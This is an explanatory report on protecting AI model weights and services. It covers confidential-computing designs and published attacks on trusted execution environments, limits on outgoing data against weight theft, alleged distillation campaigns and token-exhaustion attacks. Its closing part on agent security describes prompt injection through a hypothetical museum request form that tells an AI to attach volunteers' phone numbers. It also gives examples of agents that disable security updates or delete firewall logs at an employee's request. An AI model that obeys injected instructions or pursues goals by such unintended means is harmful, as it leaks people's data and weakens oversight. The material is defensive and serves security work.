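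Old versions of programs are another danger. If engineers replace a flawed program but forget to remove the old version from the key server's list of approved programs, an attacker can run the old version, pass attestation without forging anything, and exploit the flaw.

Whoever controls the key server can bypass these protections. The easiest choice is the cloud company's own key service, but an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account can then edit the rules and gain the right to decrypt without touching the protected environment. A developer can instead run its own key server, which it then has to build and secure, or put the key service inside the protected environment so that the key never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND as effectively requiring this last option at SL4 and SL5. It's awkward in practice because some of these environments have no permanent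 storage for a key.

Confidential computing depends on the chip maker to keep its signing keys secret and make hardware that measures software correctly. It reduces the number of people who can read the weights, but moves much of the remaining trust to a few companies whose chips customers can't easily inspect.

### Three designs

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines how the company might apply these ideas. Most of the software that serves a model changes often, and reviewing every change strictly enough to protect the weights would be slow. Anthropic's solution is to let only one small program, called a loader, handle decrypted data. The loader runs in a separate virtual machine, and the rest of the server uses it as if it were an accelerator. It accepts only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed, which ensures that several engineers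 have reviewed the code. An intruder who took over everything else on the server still could not read the weights.

This version has two gaps. Anthropic found that the features for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, so it relies on its cloud providers to secure the buildings and the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. Prompts must also be readable on the API server, a second machine that turns text into tokens. Anthropic considers that server's security equally important but doesn't describe it.

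Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests that are too demanding for a phone while protecting users' data. The service first ran only on Apple's own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026 Apple extended it to Google's cloud, using Nvidia accelerators, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements that apply in both places. The service must not keep a user's data after answering, technology rather than policy must enforce the promises, and no administrator may have special access to a running machine. An attacker must also be unable to single out one user, and outside researchers must be able to check the claims.

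An Apple device sends data only to software that Apple has approved, even when the software runs on Google's machines, so users still have to trust Apple. Apple says it will publish every program for inspection, so it would risk discovery if it approved one that copied prompts. Apple also keeps a permanent record of all the Google hardware in the service and requires proof from at least two independent vendors for the most sensitive components.

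A third design, *OpenPcc* (2026), aims for similar privacy on widely available hardware. It addresses two weaknesses of ordinary services: a provider that owns its servers can read every prompt, and one that rents them exposes prompts to the cloud company, which can examine the virtual machine's memory.

| Design | Mainly protects | Against | Still trusts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's loader | Weights and user data | Intruders and insiders elsewhere on the server | Cloud companies, code reviewers and the key server | Early research in June 2025 |
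| Private Cloud Compute on Google's cloud | User data | Staff at Apple and Google, and outside intruders | Apple's approval of software, and the chip makers | Preview from summer 2026 |
| OpenPcc | User data | The AI provider and its cloud company | The chip makers | Research design of June 2026 |

*OpenPcc* still called Anthropic and Pattern Labs' proposal a high-level design a year after the proposal was published. Apple's system is much further along, but during the preview it was still gradually gaining its full set of protections. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple's older service on its own chips continued alongside the new system, and that the companies had not disclosed which Google regions or how much capacity were involved. Apple promised an updated security guide for later in the year.

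### Attacks through the memory slots

All these designs depend on processors whose protections researchers have repeatedly broken. The best-known case is *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), an attack that a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company disclosed in October 2025. The team built an interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and its slot, and used it to observe the encrypted data passing through. They needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the team built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000.

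The researchers extracted secrets without breaking the encryption itself. Server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. An observer who recognises repeated patterns can work out some secrets from them. The researchers used this method to extract the key that a fully updated Intel server uses to prove it is genuine. They could then sign false reports for software running without any protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check by presenting a report from a different computer as their own. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine.

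Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's position that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this type. AMD took the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and planned no fix. Both companies assume that whoever runs the data centre will guard the machines. That assumption is reasonable for a developer that rents servers from a large cloud company it trusts, but much less so for one that wants protection from the cloud company or installs its model in a customer's building.

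According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's upper security levels, SL4 and SL5, require a protected environment that includes defences against physical attack. Some processor makers exclude such attacks from the threats their products are designed to resist, so a provider using those processors has to add guards, locks and tamper detection.

Forged reports are more worrying than the loss of a single machine's secrets, because the forger doesn't have to be in the data centre. An attacker could buy a server of the same type, extract its key and use it to pose as one of the provider's machines, but would still have to reach the key server and obtain the encrypted weights. The best defence is for the key server to accept only specific chips that the provider knows are in a guarded building. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such checks, and Apple's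 hardware record could serve the same purpose.

A lasting repair would require new hardware. Intel's older protection for consumer computers resisted these attacks by varying the encryption with each write, but Intel has discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* (2026) therefore considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. When The Hacker News (2025) reported on TEE.fail, there was no evidence that criminals or spies had used it, though passively observing a memory slot would be hard to detect afterwards.

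The equipment has since become cheaper and smaller. In September 2026 another group disclosed DDRop, which uses an interposer costing less than $200 to make the processor miss updates to its memory. The processor keeps using old data, which still decrypts correctly because the encryption doesn't check that the data is current. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used this on Intel machines to switch a protected virtual machine into debugging mode and forge its attestation reports. The effect on AMD was more limited, and both companies again placed the attack outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

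DDRop's board takes minutes to install. The people best placed to install it are dishonest cloud employees, technicians, police with a warrant and anyone who handles memory modules before delivery. SecurityWeek got this list from the researchers who developed Battering RAM, an earlier attack on older memory.

### Attacks by the host's own software

Other attacks require no physical access to the machines, and they defeat protections that vendors do promise. AMD designed SEV-SNP to protect a virtual machine from a malicious host. In January 2026, researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center disclosed StackWarp, which lets an attacker who controls the host run code inside a protected virtual machine on five generations of AMD processors. In response, AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* attributed the flaw to inadequate access controls and announced fixes.

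*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that interferes with the connections inside an AMD processor while it starts up. The processor's security component then operates as if it had set up protections that are missing, which lets the attacker read and change the virtual machine's memory and forge its reports. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack worked every time and needed no physical access, and that AMD had listed firmware updates.

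XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a related attack, also called Mior, that achieves much the same result by a different method. The attacker must control both the hypervisor and the server's BIOS, the software that starts the machine. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* (2026) reported in November that AMD had listed a date of 12 August for part of its fix but did not plan to give server makers the rest until December. Customers would then have to wait for their server maker's update. During such a delay, a cloud customer has little choice but to trust the host.

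Updates don't help much if the attacker has the secret from which a chip derives its signing keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting that secret from AMD's older Milan processors using only software. A key server might reasonably stop accepting reports from these processors, even if the reports show the latest firmware.

The researchers ran these attacks in laboratories, and most of the attacks targeted keys or virtual machines in general. One exception is HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory, according to a timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk. Vendors also sometimes protect against attacks they classify as out of scope. In December 2025 AMD released protections against a different physical attack, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* classed it as outside the threat model.

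A trusted execution environment (TEE) still makes attacks harder. An intruder who has taken over an ordinary server can read its memory, but one who faces a TEE also needs an exploitable flaw and often physical access to the data centre. Given the record of attacks on TEEs since 2025, a provider with very valuable weights should expect that someone will eventually get past the TEE, and plan for how much they could then steal.

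### Limits on outgoing data

At SL4, RAND advises limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold weights, which is called egress limiting. It works even if the provider does not know how the intruder got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody has stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network.

An illustrative calculation shows how much limiting outbound data can slow the theft of a model's weights. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each (the earlier example used two) takes up one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. An open connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes per second, so an intruder could copy the whole model in 800 seconds, about 13 minutes. If the servers can send out only text, at most one billion tokens a day, then at four bytes per token they can send 4 gigabytes a day. The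 same theft would take 250 days, even if the intruder used the entire channel and no customer got an answer.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the rest, again with invented figures:

| Change | Data to steal | Available per day | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 GB | 4 GB | 250 days |
| The thief shrinks the weights to a tenth of their size | 100 GB | 4 GB | 25 days |
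| The thief can use only 1% of the channel without being noticed | 1,000 GB | 0.04 GB | About 68 years |
| The provider compresses its text to a quarter and lowers the limit to match | 1,000 GB | 1 GB | 1,000 days |
| The service is a hundred times busier | 1,000 GB | 400 GB | 2.5 days |

The last row matters for the largest providers. A single limit for a whole busy service may be too loose to protect the weights, so a provider needs separate limits for small groups of machines. An intruder who controls several groups could still take a different part of the weights from each. Separate equipment also has to enforce the limits, because an intruder who takes over a server can switch off any limit enforced on that server.

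Model weights are harder to compress than text, but a thief can compress them further than a provider would, because he can accept a slightly worse model and spend weeks decompressing it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines this threat and still counts strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences. It also studies making weights less compressible, changing them continually so that stolen pieces don't fit together, and marking them so that investigators can trace a stolen copy.

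Ordinary language is very predictable, so providers can also compress answers before they cross the limit and unpack them on the other side. For the most capable models, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests an even stricter arrangement in which a weaker model outside the restricted zone writes the full answer and the strong model only answers the weaker model's short questions. A thief could then smuggle out very little data, but users would get only part of the strong model's ability.

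A provider can also make it harder to smuggle weights out in a server's outgoing messages. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that servers send messages only in reply to incoming requests, so that a thief would need an outside accomplice to keep sending requests. It combines this rule with customer identity checks and re-running a sample of requests to detect data hidden in the answers. According to the paper, Anthropic already limits outgoing data. Anthropic has considered adding another limit to its loader, right next to the decrypted weights.

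A thief who is caught halfway may have little of use, because half of a model's layers can't answer questions. But some smaller parts are valuable on their own. A company may adapt a public model to its confidential work with a separate file of adjustments. If that file is 2 gigabytes, a thief could send it out through the example's text channel in half a day. The limit protects users' data even less. The lawyer's contract might be 100 kilobytes, and 4 gigabytes would hold forty thousand documents of that size. Only encryption, access controls and deletion can protect data that small.

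A limit on outgoing network traffic doesn't prevent someone from stealing a disk, and a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. A thief who takes encrypted weights still needs the key, but he can keep his copy for years in case somebody steals the key or breaks the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore treat even the theft of encrypted weights as a security risk. A disk is more dangerous if an engineer has copied decrypted weights onto it for testing or backup, outside the protected environment, where neither attestation nor the traffic limit applies.

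## Copying or exhausting a model through its own interface

Limits on outgoing data don't stop a customer from copying a model's abilities through its answers. In the earlier example, servers that could send out a billion tokens a day would take 250 days to leak a one-terabyte model. A rival who wants a billion tokens of good answers needs only as much output as those servers can send in one day. As a paying customer, the rival can collect it over several months from answers the provider intends to send.

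Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's wishes.

### From answers to a trained copy

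Suppose a company wants its own model to review contracts as well as a leading American one does. It generates 500,000 questions about contracts, sends them to the American provider's API and stores each answer with its question. At 2,000 tokens each, the answers total a billion tokens and would cost $10,000 at an illustrative $10 per million. The company then discards the poor answers, for example by asking each question several times and keeping only answers that agree.

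During training, the student receives a question and the beginning of the teacher's stored answer, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program computes a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the student assigned to the teacher's next token. The penalty is 2.3 if that probability is 10 per cent and 0.1 if it is 90 per cent. The program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty over all the stored answers, so the student's output gradually becomes more like the teacher's.

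The teacher's text is enough to train a student model. If the API also returns the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn, for example, that the teacher gave "March" 70 per cent and "April" 20 per cent, where the text would show only "March".

The most valuable text is the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. A student model trained on it can learn the method as well as the result. Providers often restrict access to this reasoning, but The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that distillers get around the restriction by prompting the model, after it answers, to describe the thinking that might have led to its answer.

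Distillers don't need to break in, because they have working accounts and send valid requests. The firewall, the two-person rule and the trusted execution environment can all work perfectly while distillers copy the model. The provider can catch them only by finding out who they are or noticing how they use the service.

A distiller doesn't get the teacher's weights, architecture or training data. The student improves mainly on the kinds of question the distiller asked, and it needs to start from a capable base model, which takes a great many chips to train. It can also learn the style of a good answer more easily than the knowledge behind it. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, warned in April that distillation campaigns let foreign developers release models that seem as capable as American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China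 of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

Safeguards may not carry over either. A distiller who collects only answers about code and mathematics gets no examples of the teacher refusing dangerous requests, so the student can't learn refusals from that data. Kratsios also warned of lost guardrails, but he mentioned only those meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

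### What three American agencies allege

Developers made these accusations before the government did. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek were taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. Just Security also reports that Google later found similar attempts against its Gemini models. OpenAI sent a House committee a memo on the subject in February 2026, according to Mahmood's written testimony, and Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax the same month. Companies have reported proxy networks that each ran tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts at once. These counts come from the companies' own logs, which outsiders can't check, and the companies have a commercial interest in what the counts show.

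The government's fullest account is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September. The agencies allege that six companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The table combines their account with details from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

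| Company | Period alleged | Models it queried | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Reasoning, legal work and agent functions for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Software engineering and mathematics for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Software engineering and customer service for Qwen |
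| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning and software engineering for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 and its successors | Coding and agent functions for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

American developers don't offer their services in China, so the companies allegedly went through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that forward requests and hide their origin. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Central routing software chose a path for each request, removed identifying details and switched to another path when a provider blocked the first. MiniMax reportedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which suggests it already had the arrangement ready.

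The agencies are less certain about Beijing's role. They write that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence analysts generally use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55 to 80 per cent, though the agencies give no figure. Knowing about the campaigns is a much weaker accusation than directing them, and SecureWorld notes that the agencies present this awareness as an inference, without direct evidence of state coordination. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as "tacitly encouraged", which goes further than "awareness".

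Some details in the agencies' lists of distilled models are odd. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. These problems don't refute the general charge, but they are reasons not to rely on every entry.

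The agencies' largest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale alone can't establish this, because developers train large language models on trillions of tokens, and a few billion tokens would be about a thousandth of the total. But the later stages of training, which teach a model to reason and follow instructions, use far less data, and good answers from a better model could make up most of that data.

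The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. At the illustrative price above, even ten billion tokens would cost $100,000, less than 2 per cent of DeepSeek's figure. The omission is large only if it includes what American companies spent to develop the abilities, which the agencies don't estimate.

### Detecting unusual use

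The agencies want providers to look for accounts whose usage doesn't look human. Suspicious signs include a subscription that runs around the clock and a new one that immediately reaches its maximum usage or handles as much traffic as a large company. Other signs appear only when accounts are compared, such as similar payment details, coordinated timing or thousands of requests on a single topic. The agencies also recommend stricter identity checks.

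Many honest customers fit these descriptions. A small firm may run a program all night to sort its archive, and a company that has just switched from another provider may use its full allowance on the first day. Because distillers are rare, even an accurate detector will mostly flag honest customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 900 accounts belonging to distillers and 9,990 belonging to honest customers.

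Distillers can also stay below the thresholds by spreading requests across many accounts. If 10,000 accounts each sent 100 requests a day and received 2,000 tokens per request, a company would collect two billion tokens daily, while each account looked like that of a busy professional. Identity checks are better at stopping this, because 10,000 convincing identities are harder to obtain than 10,000 email addresses, but they require every customer to submit documents that the provider must then protect. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies' efforts against misuse in general have had mixed success, and that companies have to weigh prevention against easy access to their products.

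### Altering the answers

The agencies suggest that a provider that suspects an account of copying its model make the answers less useful for training, without telling the customer. Some changes leave the answers correct, such as having the model reach the same conclusion by a different line of reasoning, or vary its style so that a model trained on the answers has no consistent pattern to imitate. Others make the service worse, such as limiting how deeply the model reasons or sending the requests to a weaker model.

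Secrecy is useful because distillers who knew about the change would switch to another account. But they may find out anyway, since the agencies report that these companies run quality checks designed to detect such countermeasures. Ordinary customers have no comparable checks. A lawyer whose firm summarises contracts in bulk could get a shallower summary that misses a termination clause, and would have no reason to suspect the provider. The Next Web makes this objection, and SecureWorld adds that now the agencies have published the advice, any heavy user may wonder whether it applies to them.

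The agencies want providers to tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes to a model's responses, but providers can do this only if they know who those people are. An evaluator who uses an ordinary account, perhaps to get the same responses as the public, looks much like a distiller because both send many similar questions in a short time. If the provider secretly weakens the answers, the evaluator will underestimate what the model can do.

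They also propose differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise to a model's outputs. Stronger noise makes extraction harder but also makes answers less accurate for every customer on that setting. Differential privacy also seems poorly suited to preventing extraction, because computer scientists devised it to hide the contribution of any single record while preserving the general patterns that a distiller wants. It is more useful against someone trying to recover a particular person's data.

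A provider can reduce the harm by matching its response to the strength of its evidence. It could vary the style of its answers to a suspected account, and switch an account to a weaker model only after a person has reviewed the evidence and confirmed distillation. The agencies distinguish somewhat between suspected and confirmed distillation, but they allow secret downgrades for both.

### Sharing information between providers

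A campaign spread over four developers, several cloud companies and a dozen resellers may look small to each of them. The agencies therefore ask providers to compare internet addresses, domains, query volumes and timing with one another. For example, if the same address opens 50 accounts at each of four companies in one afternoon, the pattern is obvious only to someone who can see all 200 accounts.

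No established mechanism exists for this, and SecureWorld notes that the agencies don't specify who would convene the companies or what legal protection they would have. The White House had promised in April to share information with American developers and help them coordinate, according to PC Gamer. Developers compete for the same customers, so exchanging details about those customers could create problems under competition and privacy law. Resellers have little reason to take part if much of their income comes from the traffic in question.

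Sharing reports would also spread mistakes. If one developer wrongly flags a university whose researchers share an internet address, and three others act on the report, the university loses access to four services at once and may not learn which company made the error. A sensible scheme would need expiry dates for reports and a way to appeal. The agencies also want to involve allied nations, which would bring in more legal systems.

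In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted in May that Washington's earlier plan would worry China's developers. The September advice is more detailed, but its success still depends on model providers finding the distillers among millions of paying customers. The agencies marked the document for unrestricted sharing, so the six companies can read the list of warning signs.

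### Theft or a broken contract

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the September allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, The Next Web reported, citing Bloomberg. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The embassy had called the White House's April accusation "pure slander". TechRadar quotes an earlier denial in which the embassy stressed that Beijing takes protecting intellectual property seriously. The embassy doesn't address the particular models, dates and accounts in these replies, and the agencies have not published the logs that would let outsiders settle the matter. The dispute has added to the difficulties in talks between the two governments.

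Another response is that distillation happened but is not a security matter. The agencies themselves call the technique legitimate and useful, and their specific complaint about access is that the companies broke American providers' terms of use, which is ordinarily a dispute between a company and its customer. CyberScoop notes that AI companies and open-source groups commonly distil other systems for legitimate work, and that American developers face lawsuits from authors and artists alleging illegal training on their work. That doesn't excuse fake accounts, but it makes the developers' complaint about unauthorised copying less persuasive to outsiders.

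The agencies' case is strongest on deception. Attackers are known to use false identities, hidden locations and prompts that defeat safeguards, and the agencies classify many of these methods with MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. But the agencies' main worry is that Chinese companies will catch up, and a company that bought the same answers openly under its own name would catch up just as fast. Better account security can make this slower and more expensive, but it can't keep answers secret when the provider sells them to the public.

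Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) notes that Kratsios had already accused Moonshot over the summer of distilling Fable, one of Anthropic's most advanced models. The advisory repeats that charge. The accusation carries more authority from three agencies than from one official, but the public has no new evidence to check it against.

### Using up a customer's tokens

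An attacker can also harm a model's users by using up the tokens they pay for. OWASP, a non-profit group that catalogues software weaknesses, groups this with copying a model through its API, because both rely on sending more requests than the provider or customer intended. SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models* lists rate limits, quotas and caps on request size among the defences.

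In October 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published *Managing AI Token Consumption for Operational Resilience* with CISA and the Australian, New Zealand and British centres. They wrote it for organisations that buy AI services, a group the NSA's 2024 deployment guidance did not cover. Most of these services charge by the token, for both the text a customer sends and the text the model returns (gHale, 2026, *How to Manage SI Tokens*).

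Consumption is hard to predict, especially with agents, which reread earlier material at each step. If an agent takes 20 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the final record is 40,000 tokens long, but the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and so on, for a total of 420,000. Reusing the key-value cache makes much of this rereading cheaper, but an agent stuck in a loop can still run up a large bill without an attacker.

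The agencies describe two attacks. In a denial-of-tokens attack, someone uses up an organisation's quota or triggers its rate limits so that legitimate users lose access. In a denial-of-wallet attack, someone runs up the organisation's bill by sending complex queries or making the model process its own output repeatedly. A strict quota protects the budget but makes the first attack easier, while an unlimited account leaves the budget exposed to the second.

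If an electricity company's public chatbot shares a quota with the tool its security team uses to investigate intrusions, an attacker could use up the quota overnight with a script that keeps asking the chatbot for long answers. The analysts then couldn't use their tool to investigate a break-in by the same attacker. The security team's own use could have a similar effect in an emergency. SecurityWeek warns that a major malware outbreak might require thousands of automated investigations at once and consume a quarter's security budget in a weekend.

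The agencies' answer is to sort uses into three tiers, which ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes:

- **Top tier:** cyber defence and incident response, for which the organisation reserves capacity.
- **Middle tier:** core business functions such as compliance and policy analysis, which it monitors.
- **Bottom tier:** routine tasks such as drafting emails, which it can slow down when demand peaks.

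The agencies acknowledge that reserved capacity costs more, because the organisation pays for it even when demand is low. The tiers also need separate quotas and API keys. If the electricity company assigns its uses to tiers but leaves both tools on one account, the chatbot can still use up the analysts' share.

Token counts can also help reveal data theft. The agencies recommend sending them to the software that collects an organisation's security logs and raises alerts, because an unusual spike may mean an intruder is using the model to read and extract documents. The radar-parts firm in the earlier example would have seen a spike when the stolen account requested 400 summaries in an hour. But a new project or a faulty agent also produces a spike, and a small theft may not. The lawyer's 100-kilobyte contract comes to about 25,000 tokens, too few to notice in a large firm's daily traffic.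 An organisation therefore needs records of which account opened which document, as well as an alert on total consumption.

Cutting consumption can also create security risks. Tracey Hannan-Jones, a security consultant quoted in ITPro's *Tokenmaxxing crackdowns and AI cybersecurity risks*, warns that staff who shorten prompts may remove security instructions and rules for handling data. Tight limits can also drive employees to services that their employer hasn't approved and can't monitor.

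The agencies advise customers to spread work across several providers so that they can reroute it during an outage, to use smaller or local models for simple tasks, and to keep manual procedures ready where critical infrastructure depends on AI. Spreading the work exposes data to more companies. It may also attract suspicion, because the September advisory treats frequent switching between models and the use of outside aggregators as possible signs of distillation. CISA signed both that advisory and the October advice. A customer that plans to follow the October advice should tell its providers beforehand and ask, when negotiating contracts, whether they would notify it before switching it to a weaker model.

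## Models that act through tools, and the reporting of incidents

A model that only summarises a contract can do limited harm, because a lawyer reads the summary before anyone acts on it. An agent can search a mailbox, change a record or place an order without such a review, then use the result to choose its next step.

The application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name and a short plain-language description. To use a tool, the model writes a structured message containing, for example, the name of a calendar tool and a date. The model can't run the tool itself, so ordinary software around it reads the message, runs the tool under some account and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer.

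The permissions of that account therefore become part of the attack surface, which is everything an attacker could try to use. If an agent can read the payroll and send email, anyone who can steer the agent may be able to have the payroll emailed to them, even without an account of their own. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a trusted program that uses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

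Outsiders can steer an agent by leaving instructions in an email, web page or document for it to find later, which is called prompt injection. The attack is possible because the operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of an email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that a customer's name can never run as a command. Language models have no equally strict separation. Developers train them to give the operator's instructions priority, which helps, but this learned tendency sometimes fails.

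### A request form at a museum

A hypothetical museum lends objects to schools. Its AI agent reads the request forms that arrive by email, looks up the objects in the catalogue and prepares replies. One form asks for a Roman lamp but also contains an instruction for any AI system reading it to attach the museum's list of volunteers and their phone numbers. The list can leave the museum only if five things happen, and a control can stop each of them.

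| What happens | Control that can stop it | Weakness of the control |
|---|---|---|
| The form arrives | A filter holds forms that seem to contain instructions until a person has looked at them | A harmful instruction can resemble an ordinary sentence |
| The agent reads the form | The software labels the form as untrusted, and the model gives the museum's own instructions priority | The model doesn't always respect the label |
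| The model requests the volunteer list | The agent's account can open only the catalogue, so the request fails | Somebody may have widened the account's access for convenience |
| The model prepares an email with the list attached | The mail tool only saves drafts, and a member of staff has to send them | Busy staff may send drafts without reading them |
| The mail server starts to deliver the email | A filter on outgoing mail blocks attachments full of phone numbers | Such filters miss some personal data and block some honest mail |

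These controls differ greatly in strength. If a filter catches 95 per cent of hostile forms and its errors are independent, someone who sends 50 such forms has about a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one past it. Account permissions work however a form is worded, because an agent that can't open the volunteer list can't attach it.

The museum might also want the agent to answer volunteers, and then it would need the list. Staff could approve every email, but reading 200 drafts a day at 20 seconds each would take more than an hour. It would be better to run two agents with separate accounts, so that the one reading strangers' forms never has access to the list.

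If the list gets out anyway, switching off one computer may not be enough, because the agent may hold valid credentials for several services. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 therefore discussed containing an agent by cancelling its credentials and permissions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also noted that investigators may struggle to reproduce an incident, because an AI system can respond differently to the same input. The museum needs logs of what the agent did, stored where the agent can't change them.

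### The six agencies' advice on agents

The main joint guidance on these problems is the Australian Signals Directorate's 28-page *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The directorate wrote it with CISA, the NSA and the Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber centres. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May, and it is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies that build, sell or run agents.

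The agencies sort the risks into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its task requires. In the agencies' example, a procurement agent can reach financial systems, email and contracts, and an intruder who takes over one minor tool inherits all that access. The intruder can then approve payments, and the logs look normal because the approvals come from the agent's own account. Design and configuration risks are flaws that builders introduce from the start, such as having a system check permissions only at startup and rely on the result for the rest of the day.

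Behaviour risks include agents that pursue a goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might disable security updates, because updates require restarts. Structural risks arise from the connections between agents and tools. One agent may invent a fact, a second may treat it as true and a third may act on it. Accountability risks arise when several agents each make part of a decision and nobody can tell from their scattered logs which one caused an error.

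The categories overlap. The agencies' example of a behaviour risk is an agent that installs software updates and, at a malicious employee's request, also deletes the firewall logs. The agent followed its instructions, and the faults were that its account could delete those logs and that nothing checked whether the employee was authorised to ask.

For the design stage, the agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and keeping a register of approved agents. Agents not on the register should get no access. Developers should test agents in an isolated environment, allow only approved tools and prevent agents from changing their own permissions. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

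They recommend giving a deployed agent access and autonomy gradually. The museum might let its agent write drafts for a month, then let it send replies about opening hours, and withdraw that permission if it makes errors. An agent that is unsure how to handle a case should stop and refer it to a person. It should receive short-lived credentials for important actions only when it needs them, and a person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

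The agencies also recommend attestation for agents. This would expose tampering with an agent's software but not a prompt injection, because the museum's agent would still be running the approved code when it followed the instruction in the form.

The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The guide isn't entirely consistent, because its introduction limits agents to such tasks, its conclusion advises organisations to begin with them, and other passages describe approval procedures for high-stakes actions. The most sensible reading is that organisations should start with low-risk work and go further only once they have evidence to support it. The agencies set no threshold for low risk, but they suggest classifying each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and whether it can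 be reversed. By those criteria, drafting a reply about a Roman lamp is low-risk but making a payment usually isn't.

### A common format for tools, and its weak points

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common format for connecting agents to their tools. Linking five applications to eight services directly might require 40 separate connectors, but with a common format developers need only 13 pieces of software, one for each application and each service. ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code have adopted MCP, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*.

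When someone asks a travel assistant to plan a trip, for example, the model requests a list of flights. A program called the Model Context Protocol (MCP) client turns the request into a standard message and sends it to an MCP server, which runs the matching tool and returns the result. The protocol defines the messages but leaves much of the security to whoever builds the client and the server. For instance, verifying the caller's identity and most logging are optional. The NSA warns in its information sheet *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) that the protocol has spread faster than its security has developed.

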